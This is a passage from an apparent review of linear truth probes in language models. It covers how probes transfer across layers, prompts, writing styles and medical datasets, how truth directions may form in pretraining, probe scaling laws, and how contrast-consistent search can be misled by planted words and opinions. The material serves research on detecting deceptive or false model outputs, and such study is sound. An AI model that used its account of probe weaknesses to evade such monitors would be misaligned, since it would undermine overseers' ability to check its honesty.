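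Overlap in wording can't explain the earlier transfer results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on short sequences of text from Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, without using a model's activations, and tested it on Spanish translations of those comparisons. The classifier scored 0.49, about chance and far below the published probes. But this control only addresses resemblance between two datasets, while Haller and colleagues are concerned with resemblance to pretraining text.

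Familiarity with a claim may matter more than familiarity with its wording. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. They say a model uses much the same internal process to produce a correct answer as to produce a falsehood based on associations from pretraining. Familiar falsehoods, such as the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, would test this, but typos don't because they make true and false statements equally strange.

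### Layer, task and prompt

Poulis and colleagues varied the layer, the task and the prompt, but not the spelling. In their main model, the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes on plain statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", the AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12 and peaked in a much later layer. A researcher who looked only at layer 12, as Bürger and colleagues did, could wrongly conclude that the model barely tracks the truth of simple arithmetic.

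At layer 25, a probe fitted only to one-step sums transferred to statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. Transfer to harder sums was much worse, and a probe fitted to two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. Counting cities became difficult once the list had three names. The truth direction accounted for 17% of the variation in the activations for plain statements about cities, but only 0.5% for three-step sums.

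These failures may occur because the model can't do the arithmetic. A model has to compute (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) before it can represent 13 as the right answer, and a small model may not manage this in one pass. If it can't, there is no representation of the answer's truth for the probe to detect. The failures still limit the uses of truth probes, but they are weak evidence that the model represents the truth of sums and of facts differently.

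The prompt changed the direction too. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual statements, the resulting direction was almost at right angles to the one from the bare statement. Most of this change came from "Answer:", since the direction stayed close to the original when a control experiment removed it and kept the question. The probe may therefore be detecting that the model is about to give a verdict, which instruction-tuned models have been trained to do far more than base models.

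Even so, the question helped probes transfer between tasks. When the prompt included both the question and "Answer:", probes trained on one-step sums reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on the factual statements. Prompts of the same length that began with a nonsense phrase or "Read the following sentence" did not produce this improvement.

Right angles are also weaker evidence of separate truth directions than they seem. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared directions with a measure that gives more weight to those along which the activations actually vary:

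$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{T}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations in the test data. Suppose each activation has two numbers and only the first varies. The directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, but they rank every statement identically, so the weighted measure gives 1. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while ordinary cosine similarity, which Poulis and colleagues used, explained 56%.

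### Medical questions

Changing the dataset usually changes the writing style, the subject and how the wrong answers were written at the same time. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these changes. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and paired each with one right and one wrong answer. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles, as a textbook, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet writing. Using the textbook versions of 400 questions, they fitted linear probes in four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC on the textbook versions of the other 100 questions was 0.775.

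| What changed | Average loss in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Dataset: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 0.21 |

The clinical notes and casual versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions. The probes stayed fixed here. If an old probe still separates true from false rewritten statements, a new one could do at least as well, so the two remain at least that separable in the activations. The results may differ from those of Haller and colleagues because of the alterations, since a clinical note is compressed but written to be read. The difference may also come from the prompt, which in the medical study always included a question about whether the answer was correct.

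Mishra and colleagues are a little generous in calling the probes "largely robust" to style. An AUROC of 0.775 is 0.275 above chance, so a loss of 0.10 removes about a third of the probe's advantage over guessing. The loss was also larger for styles with higher perplexity, as Haller and colleagues would predict. When Mishra and colleagues fitted probes to a mix of all four styles, they regained about 0.06 in AUROC, so part of the loss was due to the probes' training data.

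A probe that works on one medical exam can perform close to chance on another. On MedMCQA, the probe lost about three quarters of its advantage. Rewriting 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA left the AUROC at 0.56, so their format wasn't responsible. Even combined, differences in specialty and style were too small to explain the loss. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the loss comes from how the exam's writers composed the wrong answers. The models may also know fewer of the answers.

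### Probes fitted to many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, showed that a probe fitted to one dataset can transfer badly to others. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, a logistic regression probe fitted to TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

They then fitted probes to 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight, which belonged to three other kinds. A hyperplane is the flat boundary at right angles to a probe's direction, with activations on one side classed as true and those on the other as false. The difference-of-means probe reached these accuracies:

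| Model | Training | Probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | Instruction-tuned | 70% | 65% |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | Instruction-tuned | 74% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 77% | 59% |

Variety mattered more than quantity, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The probes also combined readings from several layers, which makes them less dependent on choosing the right layer. The Mistral result is especially relevant because post-training could not have produced it. The probe also beat the model's own answers by a wide margin, as in Marks and Tegmark's tests.

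Liu and colleagues describe their results as a positive signal, and the 77% score on unseen kinds of task supports that. But a probe could score well on some of their data by detecting something other than truth. GPT-4 wrote the false versions for many of the open-ended tasks, so detecting machine-written text could help a probe in both training and testing. In three of the eight test sets, the task is to pick the best ending to a story or description, and the right answer is the plausible one.

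Ying and colleagues argue that general and topic-specific truth directions both exist, so a general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but not to lies that please the user. A single probe trained on all their datasets did well on every one, including those lies.

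The first part of the argument is right, but joint training is weaker evidence of a shared direction than it seems. Suppose a model represents each statement with two numbers, and true and false statements about medicine differ only in the first, while those about history differ only in the second. The direction $(1, 1)$ separates true from false in both sets, even though the model represents nothing common to both. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by testing on tasks left out of training.

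Steering experiments also give little evidence that the model uses a general truth direction across topics. When Ying and colleagues steered the model along topic-specific directions, it became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

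## How a truth direction forms during pretraining

Probes separate true statements from false ones in base models, which were trained only to predict text. A common objection is that the probes can't be detecting truth, because this training never rewards truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann criticize truth probes, but they reject the objection, arguing that tracking truth can help a model predict text. Suppose a web page shows a pupil's homework with the teacher's marks. After "17 × 6 = 112" the next word is probably "wrong", and after "17 × 6 = 102" it is probably "correct". A network that can check the multiplication will predict the mark better than one that can't. Tracking truth can help in the same way with fact-checks, quiz answers and newspaper corrections.

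The reply shows only that tracking truth can help a network predict text. On ordinary text it might help very little, or the network might get most of the benefit in a simpler way, for instance by recognizing the style of a careful writer.

### Reliable and unreliable speakers

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that language models infer what kind of source produced a text, rather than simply repeating the statement they have met most often. Sources differ in their beliefs and style, but some, such as the BBC and the New York Times, are both fairly reliable and similar in how they write. The paper calls what such a group shares a persona. A model that infers the persona can predict what a source will claim as well as how it will sound, so its answer to a question about vaccine safety need not depend on how many web pages make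 each claim. Because reliable sources cover different subjects, grouping them gives the model a persona that applies across topics.

Two of their experiments used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, so they are only indirect evidence about base models. In one, a probe predicted whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, using the model's activations as it processed the question. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked at about 65%, somewhat better than guessing. Because Alpaca had not yet produced any answer, the probe must have picked up something about the question. Joshi and colleagues think this was probably the style or a false assumption in the wording.

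In the other experiment they fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and rated its answers to the rest. They also rated its answers to 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-bench. As controls, they fine-tuned it on two ordinary question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO:

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on TruthfulQA | Truthful on BIG-bench misconceptions |
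|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 21% | 49% |

The questions are factually unrelated, so Alpaca can't have learned the test answers from the training ones. Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning switched the model to a truthful or an untruthful persona. The large gain on TruthfulQA may be partly due to style, since true answers on that benchmark are worded differently from false ones. On BIG-bench, the 5-point gain is well within the margin of error of about ±10 points. The fall to 31% is the only clear change on BIG-bench, so the evidence for a general switch is stronger for the untruthful persona.

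Their third experiment controls the training data completely. In a made-up arithmetic, each operator has two rules, one of which the experimenters call true. For one operator the true rule might be addition and the false one subtraction, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives either 5 or 1. Every equation begins with the name of the speaker who wrote it. Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on two versions of this world:

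- In the version with a truthful persona, speakers A and B used the true rule at least 80% of the time for every operator, and C and D at most 20%.
- In the version without one, each speaker was reliable about different operators, so nobody was reliable in general.

A probe was fitted on half the operators and tested on the other half to predict, from the activation at the equals sign, whether the network was about to give the true answer. The probe worked better when the data contained a generally reliable group. The network also extended a new speaker's reliability to operators on which it had never seen that speaker, but it did so erratically when the data had no such group.

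In the version with a truthful persona, two speakers favour each rule, so both rules are about equally common and the network can't be following frequency. But only the experimenters' label marks the rule favoured by A and B as true, and swapping the labels would leave the data much the same. The network has learned only which of two groups a speaker belongs to, as in the persona reading of truth probes.

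### What one hidden bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues also propose that truths cluster, but their account doesn't rely on speakers' names or styles. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the earth is flat. A network that represents the moon claim as false can therefore better predict the claim about the earth.

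They looked for this pattern in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled whether each event mentioned had happened. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were false. If false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false with probability 0.00044. The observed probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

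This is weak support because, in labels of this kind, an event counts as false when the text says it did not happen, as in "the troops did not attack". An article can report two such events without containing a false statement. The clustering is also weak, since one false mention raises the chance that another is false only from about 2% to about 4%.

In the toy task, the clustering is perfect. Each training example has four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects (such as "capital of France") and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes (such as "Paris"). Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. Each example also has one hidden bit, $T$. With probability $\rho$, $T$ is true and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, $T$ is false and both are random.

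Suppose the network has memorized all the correct attributes and now has to predict $y'$ from a large set $A$ of possible ones. If it ignores $T$, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the rest evenly. Its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that occurred:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\neg T} \approx -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{|A|}$$

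If it uses $T$, it can be certain of the correct attribute in true examples, at no loss, and spread its probability evenly in false ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{T} = (1-\rho)\log_2|A|$$

Subtracting leaves the binary entropy of $\rho$, which is the uncertainty about $T$ itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\neg T}-\mathcal{L}_{T} \approx -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho) = H_2(\rho)$$

With 1,024 attributes and $\rho = 0.5$, the approximate losses are:

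| | Loss on true examples | Loss on false examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network ignores $T$ | 1 bit | 11 bits | 6 bits |
| Network uses $T$ | 0 bits | 10 bits | 5 bits |

Using $T$ saves at most one bit per example, and only about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$, the value used in most of the experiments. The network doesn't receive $T$ directly, but it can infer $T$ from the opening pair. If $y$ is the attribute the network has stored for $x$, the example is almost certainly true.

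### Cancellation and normalization

To use $T$, the network has to compare the attribute it reads with the one it has stored. Ravfogel and colleagues studied how this happens in a transformer with a single layer. In the simplest version, every token has its own dimension, and each position receives the average of everything up to that point. After training, the layer treated the two tokens of a pair in mirror-image ways:

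- For a subject such as "capital of France", it added the stored attribute, "Paris", and subtracted the subject.
- For an attribute such as "Paris", it added the subject it belongs to, "capital of France", and subtracted the attribute.

When the pair is true, all of this cancels. When the text has "Rome" instead, four pieces are left over: "Paris" and "capital of Italy" with a plus sign, and "capital of France" and "Rome" with a minus sign. In symbols, the layer's contribution is

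$$\zeta = \bigl(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} + \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)}\bigr) - \bigl(\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_2 u_y\bigr)$$

Here $e$ is a token's input vector, $u$ is its output vector, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to, and the four coefficients are positive. The squared length of $\zeta$ is smaller for a true pair than for a false one by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

A truth direction forms through cancellation followed by normalization, a standard transformer step that rescales each activation to a fixed length. After cancellation alone, the vectors left by different false pairs point in different directions, so a flat boundary can't separate all of them from the true pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for their model. Normalization makes the separation possible because true pairs have shorter vectors, so rescaling enlarges whatever they have in common with false pairs.

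For example, when all four coefficients are 1, the activation at $y$ consists of a vector for the token, a vector for its position in the sequence, and half of $\zeta$, because the layer averages over two tokens. The token and position vectors have length 1, and all the parts are at right angles to each other.

| | Squared length | Position component before rescaling | Position component after rescaling |
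|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | 2 | 1 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 |
| False pair | 3 | 1 | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |

Before rescaling, the position component is the same for true and false pairs. After rescaling, a threshold of 0.65 on this component separates every true pair from every false one, so the direction that carries position has become a truth direction. Rescaling also makes the network's prediction of $y'$ more confident after a true pair than after a false one, which lowers the loss.

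### Facts before truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a version in which the network learns its own token vectors and attention, with 512 subjects and 99% true examples. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that stage it gave the stored attribute a probability near 1 in both true and false examples. A linear probe abruptly began to separate true from false only at around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples. The network's misplaced confidence in false examples fell at about the same time. This order makes sense because a network must store a fact before it can compare a word with it.

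The separation appeared later when false examples were rarer. It still emerged when 99.9% of examples were true, but not when all of them were. If the data contains nothing false, the opening pair carries no useful information, so a network that learns its own attention can ignore it. In this toy setting, then, tracking truth helps the network only if some of the training text is false. If the same held for real models, filtering every falsehood out of a training corpus could remove the benefit of representing truth, though no real corpus comes close to being free of falsehoods.

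The same order appeared with natural sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of simple assertions from the CounterFact dataset, with both assertions in a pair true or both false. The networks memorized the facts first and later separated true from false almost perfectly. But each network saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't explain why probes transfer between topics, which is the best evidence for a general truth direction.

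They also tested Llama-3-8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. They cut off each sentence before its last word and put other sentences of the same kind in front of it. The correct word was about 4.5 times as likely after two true sentences as after two false ones. The hypothesis predicts this because a model that has learned that falsehoods cluster should rely less on its stored facts after false sentences.

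Steering undid part of the damage. Ravfogel and colleagues computed the difference between the model's average activations on true and false sentences at layer 11, then added that vector, multiplied by three, during the run. The correct word tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. The model was continuing a text, which is closer to what a base model does than judging statements true or false, as in Marks and Tegmark's steering tests. However, the direction came from the same kind of sentence that it was tested on, so it could be specific to languages.

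### The same test on Pythia

In an appendix, Ravfogel and colleagues follow Pythia-6.9B through its pretraining, which predates the spread of chat transcripts on the web. They gave each checkpoint factual statements in a context that was either entirely true or entirely false. They measured how often it completed the last statement correctly and how much more uncertain its predictions were after a false context. They also fitted a probe to tell the two kinds of context apart.

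| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases, with the later one more gradual, but the resemblance is weak. By step 20,000, memorization and probe performance had each made about three quarters of their total rise, so they rose almost together. A large model is exposed to new facts throughout training, which may blur any boundary between the phases. The researchers also found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model's link between stored facts and sensitivity to false context carries over, but its specific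 mechanism may not.

Ravfogel and colleagues present their toy model as one possible route to a truth direction, and probably not the only one. Unlike the toy data, real text contains many kinds of fact with logical connections between them, and its falsehoods are not random substitutions. Most importantly, "truth" in the toy world means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. If the claim that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck appeared often enough in the training text, the toy network would store the superstition and represent it as true. The toy model therefore explains how a language model could come to represent frequency just as well as it explains how one could come to represent truth.

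Combining the two accounts might do better. People who repeat the mirror superstition may also make claims that the model already represents as false, which could shift the superstition towards the false side even if it is common. Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Ravfogel and colleagues tested this.

### Checkpoints from OLMo-3

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how well probes separate true statements from false ones at successive points in OLMo-3's pretraining. They report probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect separation.

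Wu and Wei took their statements from Wikidata5M, a large database of facts, and arranged them in minimal pairs that differ only in the words that make them true or false. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false partner replaces the army with the Marine Corps. Each false answer is the true answer for another subject, so true and false answers are the same kind of words. The rest of the sentence comes from a fixed template for each of 37 relations, such as place of birth or record label. Wu and Wei dropped facts whose subject and answer share a word. They also kept whole relations out of the training data and tested on those, so a probe can't succeed by learning facts about one relation.

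The control isn't perfect, because a classifier that uses only the words can partly identify the true statements on two of the test relations. It reaches an AUROC of 0.85 for given names, probably because a person's full name often reveals the answer even when the spelling differs slightly.

For the checkpoints, Wu and Wei used a linear probe on the last token and fitted it afresh each time, with up to a million labelled statements:

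| Point in pretraining | Probe error, 7B | Probe error, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint tested | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

Much of the separation appears very early. The earliest 7B checkpoint comes after 10,000 of about 1.4 million steps in stage 1, or less than 1%. At that point, the probe's improvement over guessing was already about 60% of what it would be at the end of the stage. At the earliest 32B checkpoint, after about 2% of stage 1, it was about 80%. The remaining improvement came slowly. Without earlier checkpoints, we can't tell whether the separation began abruptly in these runs, as it did in the toy model.

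Stage 1 is the main pretraining run. Stage 2, called midtraining, adds instructions and worked reasoning, and a final stage trains the model on long documents. For the 7B model, midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as stage 1 but lowered the error by 30%. Better data may have helped, or the midtraining data may have taught the model more of the facts. The instruction data may also have helped by making the chat format more familiar, since Wu and Wei presented each statement as a user's message in a chat. The fall in error within stage 1 is therefore clearer evidence of the effect of text prediction.

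Even that fall may have happened because the model came to represent truth more clearly over stage 1, or only because it learned more facts. A model that has never learned where an obscure actor is buried can't separate a true statement about the burial place from a false one, however well it tracks truth. Testing each checkpoint on facts that it already completes correctly would help to separate the two explanations, but Wu and Wei did not do this.

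The slow improvement suggests that the probes detect more than vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, fitted probes to early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B using pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", where a single word shows which sentence is morally loaded. Average accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly changed over the remaining 32,000 steps. In a harder version, the moral difference depended on how ordinary words combined, as in lying to protect a brother versus lying to humiliate him. Probes began to succeed on these pairs at about step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for the simple ones. Probes seem to be able to detect distinctions that need only one word's meaning well before those that depend on several words together, as truth does.

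### Larger models, lower error

Probe error also falls with model size. Wu and Wei fitted a more elaborate probe, which reads every layer and every token, to the seven base models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. A power law describes the trend, where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions:

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

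Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or about 0.86. Across four other families, the factor ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. It was 0.89 for OLMo-3, but that figure comes from only two sizes, and a line always fits two points, so it doesn't test the law.

Probes also need fewer labels in larger models. The probe needed about 8,200 labelled statements to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and about 240 in the largest. The information in the larger model is easier to find as well as more accurate. It also seems to be linear. Wu and Wei replaced the last-token probe in 13 base models with a small neural network, which can detect patterns that a single direction misses, and the average AUROC barely changed.

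Knowledge is again a confound, since larger models know more facts. Another of Wu and Wei's datasets might control for this. In it, a user makes a claim and an assistant agrees, and the probe has to detect whether the claim was false. Wu and Wei kept only the facts that a post-trained Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters had judged correctly, reasoning that larger models would know them too. The probe's error still fell with model size in all five families.

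A pair passed the filter only if the small model answered "yes" to the true statement and "no" to the false one. About 72,000 of roughly 576,000 pairs (12%) passed, fewer than the 25% that would pass if the model answered at random. The small model may have guessed many of these correctly, so part of the fall in error could still come from larger models knowing more of the facts.

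## Finding truth without labels: contrast-consistent search

A supervised probe needs labels, and people can only label a statement true if they believe it. The probe may therefore learn to predict what the labellers would say. Suppose a team labels medical claims using an outdated textbook. A model trained on newer papers might represent some of the textbook's claims as false, but a probe trained on the team's labels will fit them better if it agrees with the textbook.

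A method without labels has to use structure already in the activations. If it finds a direction that separates true from false, that separation must be fairly prominent in the model, because no labels guided the search. A supervised probe can't show this, since labels let it find even a faint pattern.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding truth without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

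### How the search works

1. Write out each yes-no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). One half of this contrast pair is true, but the method does not use which.
2. Run both halves through the model and save the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
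4. Fit a linear probe $p(x)$, the probability that $x$ is true, by minimizing the loss below over all pairs.

$$L = \underbrace{\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\bigl(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\bigr)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
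|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence term penalizes a probe that always gives 0.5, which is perfectly consistent but useless. A probe that always gives 0 satisfies the confidence term, but it calls both answers false, so the consistency term penalizes it. To answer a question, the method averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. If $p(x^+) = 0.9$ and $p(x^-) = 0.2$, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

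The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", because a probe that gets every answer backwards can score just as well. In principle, joining statements with "and" could settle this. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so the joined statement is also false, and whichever side it falls on is the false side. In their experiments, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. This uses a little label information and raises the score of an uninformative probe slightly above 50%.

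### Base models and fine-tuned models

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which they turned into choices between two answers. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news by topic, choosing story endings and answering yes-no questions. They compared CCS with asking the model directly, after shifting the model's threshold so that it gave each answer half the time. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and asking directly averaged 67.2%, excluding T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets.

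Only one of the six models is clearly a base model:

| Model | Training | Asking the model | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Pretraining only | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | Pretraining, possibly with labelled tasks | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | Fine-tuned on the same task | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
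| UnifiedQA | Fine-tuned to answer questions | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | Fine-tuned on many tasks | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

T5 is a doubtful case because Google mixed labelled tasks into the original version's pretraining. T5 also accounts for almost two thirds of the average gain, and without it CCS beats asking the model by only about 2 points.

The GPT-J result is modest. CCS was 5.7 points better than asking the model, but it recovered only about two fifths of the labelled probe's advantage over guessing. GPT-J's activations therefore contained a good deal of information about the right answers that CCS missed.

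An appendix reports that CCS judged the sentiment of Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy using a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, while a method based on the model's outputs reached 71.6%. But sentiment is an easy case because the sentence "this review expresses a positive sentiment" is true when "positive" fits the review. A direction that tracks whether a word suits its context would therefore do just as well as one that tracks truth.

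Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, provide better evidence from the Llama-2-7B base model. They ran CCS from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets. Using activations at the answer token, CCS averaged at least 99% accuracy on Marks and Tegmark's cities, Spanish translations and number comparisons, and 93% on Amazon reviews. It did little better than guessing on two reasoning datasets, with 59% on choosing causes and effects and 54% on judging whether one text implies another. Results on some other datasets depended heavily on the starting point.

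### The misleading-prompt test

CCS would be most useful when a model's output is false. To simulate this situation, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped the model would then give false answers too, even if it tracked the right ones internally. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

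This result may not show knowledge surviving behind false output, because Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. The prefix may simply have confused the model. The results also depended on where they read the activations. CCS held up in UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% in the decoder, which writes the answer.

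The test is even less informative about pretraining. GPT-J's own accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.2% with the absurd prefix, so CCS had no misleading effect to overcome.

### Arbitrary features satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would be consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-no property of the questions can be. Take a property $h(q)$ that equals 1 if question $q$ mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Then

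$$\bigl[h - (1 - (1 - h))\bigr]^2 = 0, \qquad \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

The loss is zero, the lowest possible value, although the probe answers "Yes" to exactly those questions that mention an animal.

A second theorem covers probes that are less certain. Farquhar and colleagues first correct the confidence term, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Their version squares the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, replacing each probability by one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8. Both pairs have a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.01, but the answer changes from "Yes" at 0.85 to "No" at 0.15. For any probe and any other classifier, making this replacement on the questions where they disagree gives a probe with the classifier's answers and the original loss.

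The theorems show only that such probes exist. For a linear probe to implement the animal rule, the model must have a direction along which "Yes" scores high after questions about animals and "No" scores high after the rest, and even then the search might not find it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether CCS picks up irrelevant features in practice.

### Planted words and opinions

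Farquhar and colleagues tested it by planting features in the prompts. They used T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of it called T5-FLAN-XXL, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model from DeepMind. They also tried two simpler methods without labels. One is principal component analysis (PCA), applied to the differences between the two halves of each pair, and the other sorts those differences into two clusters. They ran every method from 50 random starting points. In Chinchilla they found the following:

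- **A random word.** They added "Banana" to half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. All three methods fell to about 50% accuracy on the sentiment of the review. PCA and clustering mostly separated the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did this perfectly, while others did not, although they differed only in their starting points.
- **A stated opinion.** Each prompt reported that Alice, supposedly an expert, thought the review was positive or negative, and they chose her view at random. The methods mostly predicted Alice's view, and not the sentiment.
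- **An implied opinion.** In a task about the topic of a text, worked examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies and the right answer for other topics. PCA and clustering mostly kept giving the right answer.

A probe trained with labels still worked in these experiments, so the models still contained information about the right answer, but the planted features were more prominent. Instruction tuning seems to have made the right answer harder to displace, since the effect was clear in T5-FLAN-XXL only after several repetitions of Alice's opinion, while one was enough for Chinchilla and T5. A method without labels may therefore easily find something other than truth, particularly in base models.

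The Alice experiments suggest that a base model might represent what a speaker believes. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe for Alice's stated opinion could just be detecting whether the word she uses, such as "positive", matches the word at the end of the prompt. The results for her implied opinion are better evidence because she does not state a view about the final text.

They also varied the instructions without planting anything. On TruthfulQA, asking for literal answers free of common myths made the methods more accurate in Chinchilla, with or without a fictional professor to give the answers. They argue that instructions should not affect a method that detects knowledge. This objection is weaker, because a base model may evaluate an answer differently, or not at all, depending on the text before it.

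Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found other failures. They tested CCS and a label-based probe proposed by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) on LLaMA-30B, the model named in their summary post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. *Truth is Universal* credits them with finding that probes trained with labels can fail on negated statements. CCS uses both answers to every question, so it can't fail in quite the same way. According to Farquhar and colleagues, it sometimes found features unrelated to truth instead. This is what one would expect if consistency alone can't single out truth, as Levinstein and Herrmann argue on philosophical grounds.

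### Contrast pairs or the loss

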